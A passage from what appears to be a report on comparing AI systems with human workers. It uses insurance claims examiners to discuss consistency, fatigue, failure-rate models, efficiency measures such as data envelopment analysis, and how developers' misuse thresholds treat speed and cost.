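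### Variation within and between experts

People are also inconsistent, and a fair comparison measures their consistency in the same way as the AI's. Sara Jackson and colleagues (2017) had 49 pathologists diagnose the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart, a gap long enough that they were unlikely to remember the slides. The pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis on 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Different pathologists agreed with each other less often, on 89% of invasive cancers and 43% of atypia cases.

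Insurance staff differ from one another too. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which pairs of claims adjusters at an insurance company valued the same claim. The typical difference was 43% of the pair's average, while the company's executives had expected about 10%. The adjusters were estimating amounts of money, so the result can't be converted into a rate of disagreement on approve-or-reject decisions.

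An evaluator therefore needs to know how often an examiner repeats their own decision and how often two examiners agree. The first corresponds to how often repeated runs of one AI system agree. The second has no direct counterpart among copies of one model, because two copies differ no more than two runs do.

### Why copies share errors

Copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers learned in training) and usually the same instructions and tools. Runs still differ because the software picks some words at random and because of tiny numerical differences in the computation. But if the model learned a wrong rule about flood damage, every copy has it. Two examiners trained at different firms may have learned different rules, so one can catch the other's mistake.

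When METR runs an AI repeatedly on the same task, the runs often all succeed or all fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and varies on the rest. Voting can't change the result on the first two groups. Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous. If every task of a given length had been equally hard for a given AI and its runs had been independent, only about 60% would have been.

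Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, observed 106 agents built on nine models as they analysed medical data. The agents gave a wrong answer or none on 30% of tasks. If errors had been independent and equally likely for every agent and task, exactly one of two agents would have been right on 42% of tasks (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). For pairs that shared a model, the figure was only 19%. Agents that share a model therefore disagree often enough for a second run to be informative, but much less often than independent workers with the same average accuracy would.

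The insurer could mix models from different companies, which helps if their errors differ. But Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one large set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Human examiners who learned from the same faulty manual will also make the same mistakes, and a panel of five would charge $125 to vote on a claim.

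Shared errors matter most when an insurer replaces many people with many copies of one model. If one of 40 examiners misreads a policy clause, that examiner may wrongly decide about one-fortieth of the claims that involve it, and colleagues may notice that their decisions differ. If the AI system misreads the clause, it can decide all of those claims wrongly, with no disagreement to reveal the problem.

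### How people tire

In the best-known experiment on sustained attention, from 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move in steps around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The task was modelled on watching a radar screen. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26–28% in each later half-hour. When they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance no longer declined.

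Long working weeks reduce hourly output as well as attention. John Pencavel (2014) analysed records of British munitions workers, most of them women, from the First World War. Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56. The records count items produced, so they measure throughput but not accuracy.

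Studies of whether fatigue makes radiologists less accurate give mixed results. Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures in 60 bone examinations before and after a day's work. The chance that they would rate an abnormal examination as more suspicious than a normal one fell from 88.5% to 85.2%. In breast screening, two readers normally go through a batch of mammograms in the same order, so they might tire on the same ones. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) reversed the order for one reader in a trial with nearly 1.2 million women, but the cancer detection rate was almost unchanged, at 0.88% with the reversed order and 0.87% with the same order.

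The most famous result, which is also the most doubtful, comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues of 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that, because favourable rulings take longer, much of the pattern could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break. The data don't show how much of the pattern came from hunger rather than scheduling, or which rulings were right.

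### Whether AI systems tire

A model's weights don't change as it works, so if the insurer starts a fresh run for every claim, the thousandth run begins in the same state as the first. One copy could then work all 168 hours of a week and decide 3,360 claims, while an examiner decides 80 in 40 hours. Its tenfold advantage in speed becomes a 42-fold advantage in weekly throughput.

Performance can still fall within a single run. A model works from its context, the text available to it, including its instructions, earlier steps and tool results. The context grows as a run continues, and models often use long contexts less well than short ones. Ali Modarressi and colleagues (2025) asked models to find facts that shared few words with the question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% with short texts to 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones handle much longer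 texts.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how well models could count repeated items in a list. One frontier model was right at nearly every length up to 317 items, then failed within a narrow band. The limit also depends on the format, as another frontier model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. Checking Mackworth's observers every half-hour would have revealed their gradual decline, but a model that fails suddenly could pass an early check perfectly and be useless soon afterwards.

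Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models became more likely to err when their context contained their own errors, though models that reason before answering largely avoided this. A tired examiner recovers overnight, but an AI agent's mistake stays in its context until somebody removes it or restarts the run.

Evidence on agents that do many tasks in a row is less worrying. Jiang and Colditz gave each of their 106 agents 20 tasks and a notebook that carried notes from one task to the next. The agents gave wrong or missing answers on 31% of the first ten tasks and 29% of the last ten. However, the agents examined the data before choosing a method on 83% of the early tasks and only 68% of the later ones. Agents that had checked more on earlier tasks made fewer errors on the next one, so the decline in checking might eventually have lowered accuracy.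 But every agent did the tasks in the same order, so Jiang and Colditz can't separate the effect of continued work from differences between the tasks. The later tasks may have been easier or needed less checking.

Long runs from the same starting point can also end very differently. *Business Arena* (2026) had models run a simulated business ten times each. Differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in final results, and differences between runs of the same model for the other 35.2%, so an evaluator can't assume from one long run that the next will go the same way.

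### The constant-failure-rate model

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple account of why agents fail at longer tasks. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, where minutes measure how long a person would need. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

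Here *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. For an agent with a half-life of two hours, an eight-hour task contains four half-lives, so the chance of success is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. To find the longest task that the agent completes 99% of the time, set *S*(*t*) to 0.99:

*t* = 120 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ 1.7 minutes

The model fits work with many steps, where a failure at any step can ruin the whole task. It also implies that agents don't tire, since the risk of failure in the next minute is the same however long the task has lasted.

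METR's results fit the model only roughly. A constant rate implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was a quarter to a sixth. Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which replaces *t*/*h* in the formula with (*t*/*h*)^*k*. The failure rate falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

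These curves can agree at 50% and differ enormously elsewhere. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, they give:

| Curve | Success on half-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 84% | 6% | 104 seconds |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 74% | 20% | 6 seconds |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 80% | 20% | 73 seconds |

Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. An insurer that needs 99% accuracy can't calculate it from a 50% horizon and has to measure it directly on many short tasks.

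The failure rate may also only appear to fall because the data mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. It fails 28% of one-hour tasks. Between four-hour and eight-hour tasks, its success rate drops by only about 8% for each extra hour, because nearly all the long tasks it completes are the easier kind. The overall failure rate therefore appears to fall, although it is constant on every task. People's even lower *k* could have the same cause, since METR's human data combine workers of different ability.

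Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no success curve of the kind METR plots can rule out a failure rate that rises within tasks. Repeated runs can help detect one. If the rate is constant, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult two-hour task succeeds. If the long run succeeds less often, the rate rises as the work continues.

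Zhao found no evidence of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's data. The rate seemed to rise for all five leading models in the older data and for nine of ten models in the newer data, but for none of those ten when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short one that goes on for longer. If long tasks are harder for AI in ways that human time doesn't capture, that would also make the rate appear to rise. Settling the question would require experiments that run the same task at several lengths. Ord's constant rate remains useful for rough estimates, but it is weak evidence that agents don't tire.

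### A test for both sides

To compare endurance, the insurer can have examiners and the AI system each work through a day's claims, which is 16 in eight hours at the examiner's usual pace. It should shuffle the claims separately for each examiner and each AI run, so that hard claims are equally likely to come early or late. This avoids the problem with both the parole data and the agent cohort. The evaluator then compares accuracy on the first four claims with accuracy on the last four.

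Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% power takes about 680 early decisions and 680 late ones on each side. The examiners would need 170 working days, or one week for 34 people, at a cost of $68,000. Running the same 2,720 claims through the AI system costs $2,720. The test would need many more days if the fall were smaller or if examiners differed greatly in how fast they tire.

Both sides should work as they would in practice. Examiners should take their usual breaks, and the AI system should restart as often as the insurer plans to restart it. If the system will start afresh on every claim, it should do so in the test too, and any decline over the day would then point to a change in the provider's service rather than a long context. If it has to keep notes on a series of linked claims, restarting after each one would hide any decline caused by a long context. A run without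 restarts is still worth doing as a separate stress test, as is a day without breaks for examiners if the insurer sometimes demands one.

The same test can measure consistency. The AI system can decide each claim five times, with the claims in a different order each time. Examiners can decide a subset of the claims again some months later, with names and dates changed so that they don't recognise them. The evaluator can then calculate, for both the AI system and the examiners, how often a second decision agrees with the first and how accurate a majority of five would be.

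If the examiners' accuracy falls by five points during the day and the AI system's doesn't, the two may be equally accurate in the morning but not in the late afternoon. The insurer should then report the speed and cost ratios for the hours when accuracy is equal, and treat the later hours as a comparison in which the AI system is also more accurate. It could also test whether giving the examiners another break would close the gap.

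## Combining speed, cost and quality into one judgement

The insurer now has separate figures for accuracy, speed, cost, checking, consistency and endurance, and must choose who decides its claims. If one option is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one, it dominates the other, and the choice is easy. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how many dollars or minutes it is worth spending to avoid a wrong decision. Methods for ranking the options differ mainly in where this value comes from.

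### Dominance and the frontier

Suppose the insurer has four ways of deciding a claim. The latencies include time spent waiting, and the senior examiner has the longest queue:

| Option | Cost per claim | Wrong decisions | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examiner | $25 | 10% | 5 hours |
| AI system alone | $1 | 10% | 3 minutes |
| AI system with review | $11.83 | 1% | 2 hours |
| Senior examiner | $40 | None | 24 hours |

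The AI system alone dominates the ordinary examiner because it is cheaper, faster and equally accurate to within the margin of the test. Neither AI option dominates the other or the senior examiner, who makes no mistakes. The frontier is therefore the last three options. The insurer can drop the ordinary examiner without putting a price on a mistake or an hour's delay.

*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) gives a real example of a frontier, for language models answering medical questions. It compared the models on estimated ability, ability per dollar and ability per second, and four were on the frontier. Three of them each led on one measure. The fourth, Llama-4-maverick, led on none, but no other model was at least as good on all three. The two ratios are a weakness because ability estimates of this kind usually have no natural zero. For example, a model with an ability of 3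 that costs $2 has more ability per dollar than a model with an ability of 1 that costs $1. Adding 3 to every ability leaves the differences between models unchanged, but it puts the $1 model ahead.

An option can be on the frontier without being good. A coin toss is free and instant, so no option in the table dominates it. Dominance also becomes rarer as evaluators add measures, and an evaluator who wants to avoid a verdict can nearly always find another one to add. If two options' results were independent across measures, one would dominate the other 25% of the time with three measures and 3% with six.

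### Scores that merge speed and accuracy

Psychologists have often wanted a single number for speed and accuracy, because some people in an experiment hurry more than others. In 1978, Townsend and Ashby proposed the inverse efficiency score:

inverse efficiency = average time of correct responses / share of responses that are correct

Lower is better. Someone who averages 652 milliseconds with 5% errors scores 652/0.95, or 686 milliseconds.

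*Combining Speed and Accuracy in Cognitive Psychology* (Bruyer and Brysbaert, 2011) describes an experiment where the inverse efficiency score helped. People had to name the emotion in faces that researchers had blended with a neutral expression. They took longest when the face was 30% emotional. At 10% they could no longer recognise the emotion, but they answered faster, so response times alone made the faintest expressions look easier. The score correctly kept getting worse as the emotion became fainter, because accuracy had dropped. An AI agent that gives up quickly on hard tasks would also look good if judged on speed alone.

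But careless work can also get a better score. An examiner who takes 15 minutes and is right 60% of the time scores 15/0.6 = 25, while one who takes 30 minutes and is right 95% of the time scores 30/0.95 = 31.6. The faster examiner has the lower, and therefore better, score despite being wrong eight times as often.

If right and wrong answers take equally long, the formula is the cost-of-pass measured in minutes. It assumes a mistake loses only the time needed to get a right answer, here 25 to 32 minutes. Working at the hasty pace saves 15 minutes a claim but adds 35 mistakes per hundred claims, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake takes less than 15/0.35, or about 43 minutes, to undo. Few insurers could undo a wrongly rejected claim that quickly. Correct answers per hour, another popular score, has the same fault because it is essentially the reciprocal of the inverse efficiency score,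 as *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* points out.

Bruyer and Brysbaert had hoped to recommend the inverse efficiency score, which divides response time by accuracy, but ended up warning against relying on it. The division multiplies the time by 1.1 at 90% accuracy, 1.4 at 70% and 1.7 at 60%, so the penalty grows faster as accuracy falls. It also adds noise. In a French study of more than 38,000 words, word frequency explained 33% of the variation in response times but only 12% of the variation in inverse efficiency. The two measures were equally informative only for words that people got right at least 90% of the time. Bruyer and Brysbaert advise against using the score below that level, or when faster responses come with more errors, which is when a combined score would be most useful. The noise matters for AI evaluations too,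 because many have few tasks, and with only 20 tasks, two extra errors change accuracy by ten percentage points.

The balanced integration score tries to give speed and accuracy equal weight. The evaluator converts each to standard units, by subtracting the average of everyone in the comparison and dividing by the standard deviation, and then subtracts time from accuracy:

balanced score = standardised accuracy − standardised time

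Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, recommend the balanced score for comparing groups that may have made different trade-offs between speed and accuracy. In an earlier simulation, they varied only how much evidence simulated participants gathered before answering. Gathering more evidence made participants slower and more accurate but no more able. The balanced score changed much less than the inverse efficiency score, so it is a reasonable tool for testing whether two groups differ in ability.

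It is a poor tool for choosing between an AI system and a person, because the result depends on who else is in the comparison. Here are the scores of the same two examiners, alone and with a third added:

| Third examiner | Hasty examiner (60%, 15 minutes) | Careful examiner (95%, 30 minutes) | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 43 minutes |
| 90%, 120 minutes | −0.54 | 1.40 | 5 hours |
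| 50%, 30 minutes | 0.98 | 0.68 | 37 minutes |

When one of two examiners is faster and the other is more accurate, their balanced scores always tie. Adding a slow third examiner puts the more accurate one ahead, and adding an inaccurate third examiner puts the faster one ahead. As the last column shows, this happens because the balanced score gives the same ranking as adding up time and mistakes, with each mistake counted as the standard deviation of time divided by the standard deviation of accuracy. Equal weighting therefore bases the penalty for a mistake on how varied the group is, not on the harm the mistake does.

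### Farrell's efficiency

Economists who study farms and factories have a similar problem, with more quantities to combine. *Recent Developments in Frontier Modelling and Efficiency Measurement* (Coelli, 1995) explains why a simple ratio such as tonnes of wheat per hectare is misleading. It counts only land, so a farmer can raise it by using too much labour, machinery and fertiliser. The number of correct decisions per human minute has the same defect, because an insurer can raise it by spending more on computation.

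In 1957 the economist Michael Farrell proposed a measure of efficiency that counts several inputs at once. *The Tale of Two Research Communities* (Førsund and Sarafoglou, 2003) describes how Farrell built a frontier from the best observed practice and asked how far a producer could shrink all its inputs by the same proportion and still produce the same output.

Suppose a second insurer has three equally accurate ways of working, with these inputs per correct claim:

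| Option | Human minutes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 20 | $30 |
| AI system with full review | 12 | $11 |
| AI system with more computation and a short review | 6 | $25 |

The costs include wages and overheads. This insurer also counts human minutes separately, because trained examiners are scarce and it can't simply hire more.

Both AI options dominate the examiner, and neither dominates the other. Farrell's measure adds how far behind the examiner is. The insurer could send about 70% of claims through the full review and 30% through the short one, which would take

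0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 ≈ 10.2 minutes

0.7 × $11 + 0.3 × $25 ≈ $15.20

per correct claim. That is about 51% of the examiner's minutes and 51% of the examiner's cost, so the examiner's technical efficiency is about 0.51.

This figure can be calculated without prices, but choosing the best mix requires them. If the insurer values each scarce minute at $1 on top of wages, the mix costs about $25.40, while the cheapest option, sending every claim through the full review, costs $23. Economists call the ratio of the cheapest cost to the mix's cost, about 0.90, allocative efficiency. Multiplying the earlier figure by this ratio gives the examiner's overall efficiency, 0.51 × 0.90 ≈ 0.46, which is also $23 divided by the examiner's $50 cost.

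### Data envelopment analysis

With three options and two inputs, one can draw the frontier on a graph. In *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978) gave a general method for many producers, inputs and outputs, which became known as data envelopment analysis. They intended it for public programmes, whose outputs have no market price. Their example was a school whose outputs included arithmetic scores, attitudes to the community and the ability to tread water.

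The calculation is a linear program, which finds the best value of a quantity subject to limits that are all simple weighted sums. For the examiner it is:

Minimise θ, subject to

12*a* + 6*b* + 20*c* ≤ 20θ

11*a* + 25*b* + 30*c* ≤ 30θ

*a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 1, with *a*, *b* and *c* at least 0

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of work that go to the full-review AI, the short-review AI and the examiner. The first line limits the mix to θ times the examiner's minutes, the second does the same for money, and the third requires at least as much output as the examiner produces. The solution is *a* ≈ 0.70, *b* ≈ 0.30, *c* = 0 and θ ≈ 0.51, as before.

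A second form of the same problem shows where the exchange rate comes from. The evaluator weights the inputs and output, then divides weighted output by weighted inputs. The evaluator chooses the weights that make this ratio as high as possible for the producer being rated, without letting any producer's ratio exceed 1. For the examiner, those weights value a human minute at $2.33. At that rate, both AI options cost $39 per correct claim and the examiner costs $76.67, so the examiner's ratio is 0.51. Any other exchange rate would lower that ratio.

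Data envelopment analysis scores each producer on the weights that suit it best, which is sensible when nobody can agree on prices. If a school looks inefficient even on those weights, the choice of weights can't be the reason. But a producer can score 1 by being best at something trivial. If the insurer added electricity to its list of inputs, the examiner, who presumably uses the least, would get a perfect score with all the weight on electricity. A score of 1 doesn't rule out waste either. A full review that cost $11 and took 14 minutes would score 1 on cost alone, although the 12-minute version dominates it. Charnes and colleagues therefore call a producer efficient only if it scores 1 and has no such waste.

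Researchers have used data envelopment analysis on language models since at least 2022, when *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* proposed it for comparing them. *CP-Agent* (2026) applied it to ways of getting models to solve programming problems, with cost as the input and the share solved on the first submission as the output. The paper's own method got a perfect score of 1 with all three underlying models, but so did one of those models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, on its own. A perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper used a version of the analysis that allows the best achievable ratio of output to cost to change with scale. This version always gives a 1 to the cheapest method, however poor its results, and to the most accurate method, however expensive it is.

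### When only AI systems are on the frontier

In the second insurer's example, both options on the frontier use AI, so the examiner's 0.51 measures distance from AI performance. It does not show that the examiner is slow or careless by human standards.

Suppose the price of computation falls tenfold. Computation accounts for $20 of the short-review option's $25 cost, so that cost falls to $7. The option takes 6 minutes and now dominates all the others. The examiner's efficiency drops from 0.51 to 0.30, even though the examiner's work hasn't changed.

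A few extreme producers can make all the others look equally inefficient. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* compared the price and quality of 318 language models in March 2026. Only two were on the frontier, both from the company Liquid and both priced at a cent per million tokens. The average efficiency was 0.087, and 88.7% of the models scored below 0.2. These low scores are due more to how cheap the two Liquid models were than to any weakness in the other 316. If people were included in such a comparison, the scores of a good and a bad examiner might differ only in the third decimal place.

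The insurer can avoid this by drawing separate frontiers for people and AI. Suppose its best examiner uses 16 minutes and $24 per correct claim. The typical examiner's efficiency is 0.80 relative to the best examiner, whose efficiency is 0.64 relative to the original AI frontier. Multiplying the two gives the earlier 0.51. Training might improve the first factor. The second factor measures the gap between people and AI, and it is the only one that changes when computation gets cheaper.

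Economists split changes over time in a similar way, into movement of the frontier and movement towards or away from it. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* found that between early 2023 and early 2024, the frontier for language models improved by a factor of 2.91, while models' efficiency relative to it fell to 0.73 times its earlier level. Multiplying the two gives an overall improvement by a factor of 2.13. Models became better value even though they fell further behind the frontier, so a falling efficiency score doesn't necessarily mean that models are getting worse.

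### Separating luck from inefficiency

Data envelopment analysis treats every result as an accurate measure of efficiency. An AI system's lucky run therefore becomes the standard for everyone else, and an examiner who happened to get unusually hard claims looks inefficient.

Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt (1977), in *Formulation and Estimation of Stochastic Frontier Production Function Models*, proposed a way to allow for luck:

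*y*ᵢ = *f*(*x*ᵢ) + *v*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is what producer *i* makes from inputs *x*ᵢ, and *f* is the most that producers can normally make from those inputs. The term *v*ᵢ is luck, good or bad, and *u*ᵢ is inefficiency, which can only reduce output. Their example is a farmer who loses a crop to drought. Older methods would score the farmer as inefficient, but in this model the loss is part of *v*ᵢ.

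Nobody observes luck (*v*) and inefficiency (*u*) separately, so the analyst has to assume the shape of their distributions. Analysts usually treat luck as symmetrical and inefficiency as lopsided, and the method uses that difference to tell them apart. Coelli's main criticism is that no theory justifies choosing one lopsided shape over another. *Model Uncertainty under Non-Gaussian Errors* (2026), which uses a Bayesian version of the method, still has to start from a guess at the median producer's efficiency, which it sets at 0.75.

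The method also needs a lot of data. Aigner and colleagues tested it on simulated samples of 50. When luck varied more than inefficiency, the parameter for the spread of inefficiency was set at 0.41, but the estimates averaged 0.12. The method had counted most of the inefficiency as luck, and doubling the sample to 100 made no noticeable difference. An AI evaluation with five systems and a dozen people is far too small for this method, and many evaluations publish only averages, without each person's time, cost and results.

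The repeated runs used to test consistency are a better option than guessing at the shape of luck, because they measure it directly.

### Total factor productivity and quality

Statistical agencies face the same problem for whole industries. The simplest measure, labour productivity, is output divided by hours worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that it can rise for many reasons, including greater use of machines, energy and materials. If an insurer replaces examiners with AI, its labour productivity will rise sharply even if the AI costs more than the examiners did.

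Total factor productivity divides output by all inputs combined. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Handbook of Methods*, the inputs are hours worked, the services of capital such as equipment and buildings, and purchases such as electricity and materials. The agency combines them with a Törnqvist index, which weights the proportional change in each input by its average share of total cost.

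Suppose an insurer makes the same number of correct decisions in two years. In the first year it spends $90,000 on labour and $10,000 on computation. In the second it halves the hours and triples the computation, with wages and prices unchanged, so it spends $45,000 and $30,000. Labour's share of cost averages 75% and computation's 25%, so combined inputs change by a factor of

0.5^0.75 × 3^0.25 ≈ 0.78

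Labour productivity doubles, but total factor productivity rises by only 28% (1/0.78). The extra computation accounts for the difference.

The calculation requires the quantity and price of every input in both years. AI evaluations typically report a bill or a number of tokens. A bill combines price and quantity, and a token takes different amounts of computation in different models. Chip-hours would be a better measure, but outsiders seldom know them. The index also fails for an insurer that used no computation in the first year, because multiplying zero by any finite number can't give $30,000.

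Output is just as hard to measure when quality changes. For about a third of the output of British public services, the Office for National Statistics assumes that output equals inputs, so measured productivity can never change. If an insurer used this method and moved its claims from the examiner at $25 to the AI system at $1, its measured output would fall by 96%.

The alternative is to count what the service delivers and adjust for quality. The Office for National Statistics does this in seven service areas, including healthcare and education. Counting only correct claims is a crude version of this adjustment, though it gives a claim for an umbrella the same weight as a claim for a house fire. Statisticians usually weight different services by what they cost to provide. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*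 (2025) accepts other weights only where there is a clear case that they better reflect the service's value. That case seems strong for AI, because its costs can fall very quickly while the value of a correct decision stays the same.

Quality adjustments can also credit a service with improvements it didn't cause. The Productivity Institute's *Public Sector Productivity* gives the example of education, where pupils' results also depend on their home life and motivation. If complaints to the insurer fell in the year it introduced AI, the reason might be a mild winter with fewer burst pipes. Comparing AI and people on the same claims avoids this problem, which is one advantage of a controlled evaluation over official statistics.

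### Putting prices on errors and delay

The methods so far take their exchange rates between speed, cost and quality from the spread of the data, each producer's best case or market prices. In a utility function, these rates are explicit. For example, the formula by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues subtracts the cost of resources from the value of performance. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* argues that a buyer can't use a frontier to choose between a cheap model that often makes mistakes and an expensive one that rarely does. It settles the choice by putting dollar prices on mistakes, delays and refusals to answer.

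For the four options at the start of this section, leaving out refusals, the total cost of a claim is

total = price + *c* × chance of a mistake + *d* × hours of delay

where *c* is the cost of a wrong decision and *d* the cost of an hour's delay. The ordinary examiner always loses to the AI system alone, so only the other three matter:

| Cost of a mistake | Cost of an hour's delay | AI system alone | AI system with review | Senior examiner | Cheapest |
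|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1 | $11 | $15 | $64 | AI alone |
| $1,000 | $1 | $101 | $24 | $64 | AI with review |
| $10,000 | $1 | $1,001 | $114 | $64 | Senior examiner |
| $10,000 | $5 | $1,001 | $122 | $160 | AI with review |
| $1,000 | $50 | $104 | $122 | $1,240 | AI alone |

In the first three rows, only the cost of a mistake changes, and each option is best in one row. When the cost of delay then rises from $1 to $5 an hour, the senior examiner is no longer the best option. At $50 an hour, even the two-hour wait for a review costs more than the mistakes it prevents.

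The points where the ranking changes are more useful than any one row. If each hour of delay costs $1, the AI system alone is cheapest when a mistake costs less than about $142, the reviewed system is cheapest from there up to about $5,000, and the senior examiner is cheapest beyond that. An insurer that doesn't know whether a mistake costs $500 or $2,000 doesn't need to find out, because the reviewed system is cheapest either way.

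These switching points can be low. On difficult questions from a mathematics test, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* found that reasoning models offered the better trade-off once a mistake cost more than one cent. When a mistake cost as little as ten cents, a single large model often beat a cascade, which tries a cheap model before an expensive one. The paper concludes that businesses should usually use the most powerful model available, because errors in meaningful work cost far more than the computation. This advice depends on the stronger model being more accurate, and the models studied date from 2025 or earlier.

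A formula like this can misprice delay. The cost of delay rarely rises by the same amount each hour, since a payment that arrives a day after a deadline may be worthless. An insurer might also set that cost at zero because the customer does the waiting. But a reader can see and dispute these assumptions more easily than a standard deviation or a set of weights inside a linear program.

### One index or several measures

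A single index is convenient because a manager has to choose one option, and a chart of progress over time is easier to read with one line than with six. Stating the index's weights in advance also stops people from changing their minds about what matters after they see the results.

Readers can't recover the separate measurements from a combined score. If they know only that an AI system scored 25 and a person 31.6, they can't tell whether the system was faster or more accurate, and they can't redo the comparison for work where mistakes matter more. The choice of unit can also change which option comes out ahead. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting never lowered the frontier cost in dollars. They point out that it could become very effective if the buyer counts waiting time instead, because the votes can run in parallel and take little longer than one.

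An evaluator should always publish speed, cost and quality separately, and combine them into a total only for a particular decision, stating the prices used and the points at which the ranking would change. Data envelopment analysis suits an organisation with dozens of similar units and no agreed prices, such as an insurer comparing its branch offices. Scores that merge speed and accuracy are best kept for laboratory experiments.

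A short report on the claims system, using the main example's figures, could look like this:

| Item | What to report | Claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Task and people | Type of work, who took part, tools, pay | Approve-or-reject decisions; current examiners at $50 an hour |
| Accuracy | Both results, the margin and the interval | 90% each on 1,240 claims; 3-point margin; interval of 2.4 points either way |
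| Types of mistake | Harmful mistakes separately | Wrong approvals and wrong rejections, each with its own margin |
| Speed | Working time, and latency at a stated load | 30 and 3 minutes; 300 and 3.3 minutes at 1.8 claims an hour |
| Cost | Cost per correct result, what it includes, date and provider | $27.78 and $1.11, without review or set-up |
| With checking | The same review for both sides | $35.83 and $11.83 a claim, 99% accuracy for both |
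| Repeated and long work | Agreement between runs, early and late accuracy | Five AI runs per claim, repeat decisions by examiners, first and last four claims of the day |
| Verdict | Dominance, or the prices at which the ranking changes | AI alone dominates the ordinary examiner to within the margin; review pays if a mistake costs over about $120, ignoring delay |

Evaluators should mark anything they have not measured as "not measured". An employer who sees this beside endurance knows to test it before giving the system a full day's work, whereas an evaluator combining the results into an index would have to leave endurance out or guess its value.

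## Applying the measures to misuse thresholds

A cheaper, faster AI system benefits an insurer, but it may also benefit a criminal. A model that attacks computers no better than a human specialist could still be dangerous if each attack costs a twentieth as much. Developers of advanced models have published policies that set out how capable a model must be before they strengthen its safeguards. These policies mostly describe what a model can do, and rarely how quickly or cheaply it can do it.

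### What a threshold triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each type of risk it tracks. At the "High" level, a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model. At the "Critical" level, a model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

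Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one for cyberattacks or biological weapons, Google recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Google can release the model only after internally reviewing a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also sets slightly lower "alert thresholds", in case a model reaches the full level before the next assessment.

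### Speed, scale and cost in the current wording

OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks comes closest to covering scale. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The danger OpenAI describes is a greater volume of attacks, which needn't be new or clever. But OpenAI gives no figure for volume, speed or cost. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that a model could help human attackers enormously before it automated anything. OpenAI lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, so it could count such help but doesn't have to.

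The Critical cyber level depends on skill and independence. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Read literally, this definition would include a model that spent a year and $10 million on each system.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can help people with basic technical training create known threats. It reaches Critical if it can help experts create new threats or can complete all the engineering without people. Neither definition includes time or money, although OpenAI lists more frequent attacks among the dangers at the High level.

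Cost affects which risks OpenAI tracks. One criterion is that nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. A large fall in cost could therefore make a risk count as new. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly covers large-scale cyberattacks that become possible because AI lowers the barriers to entry.

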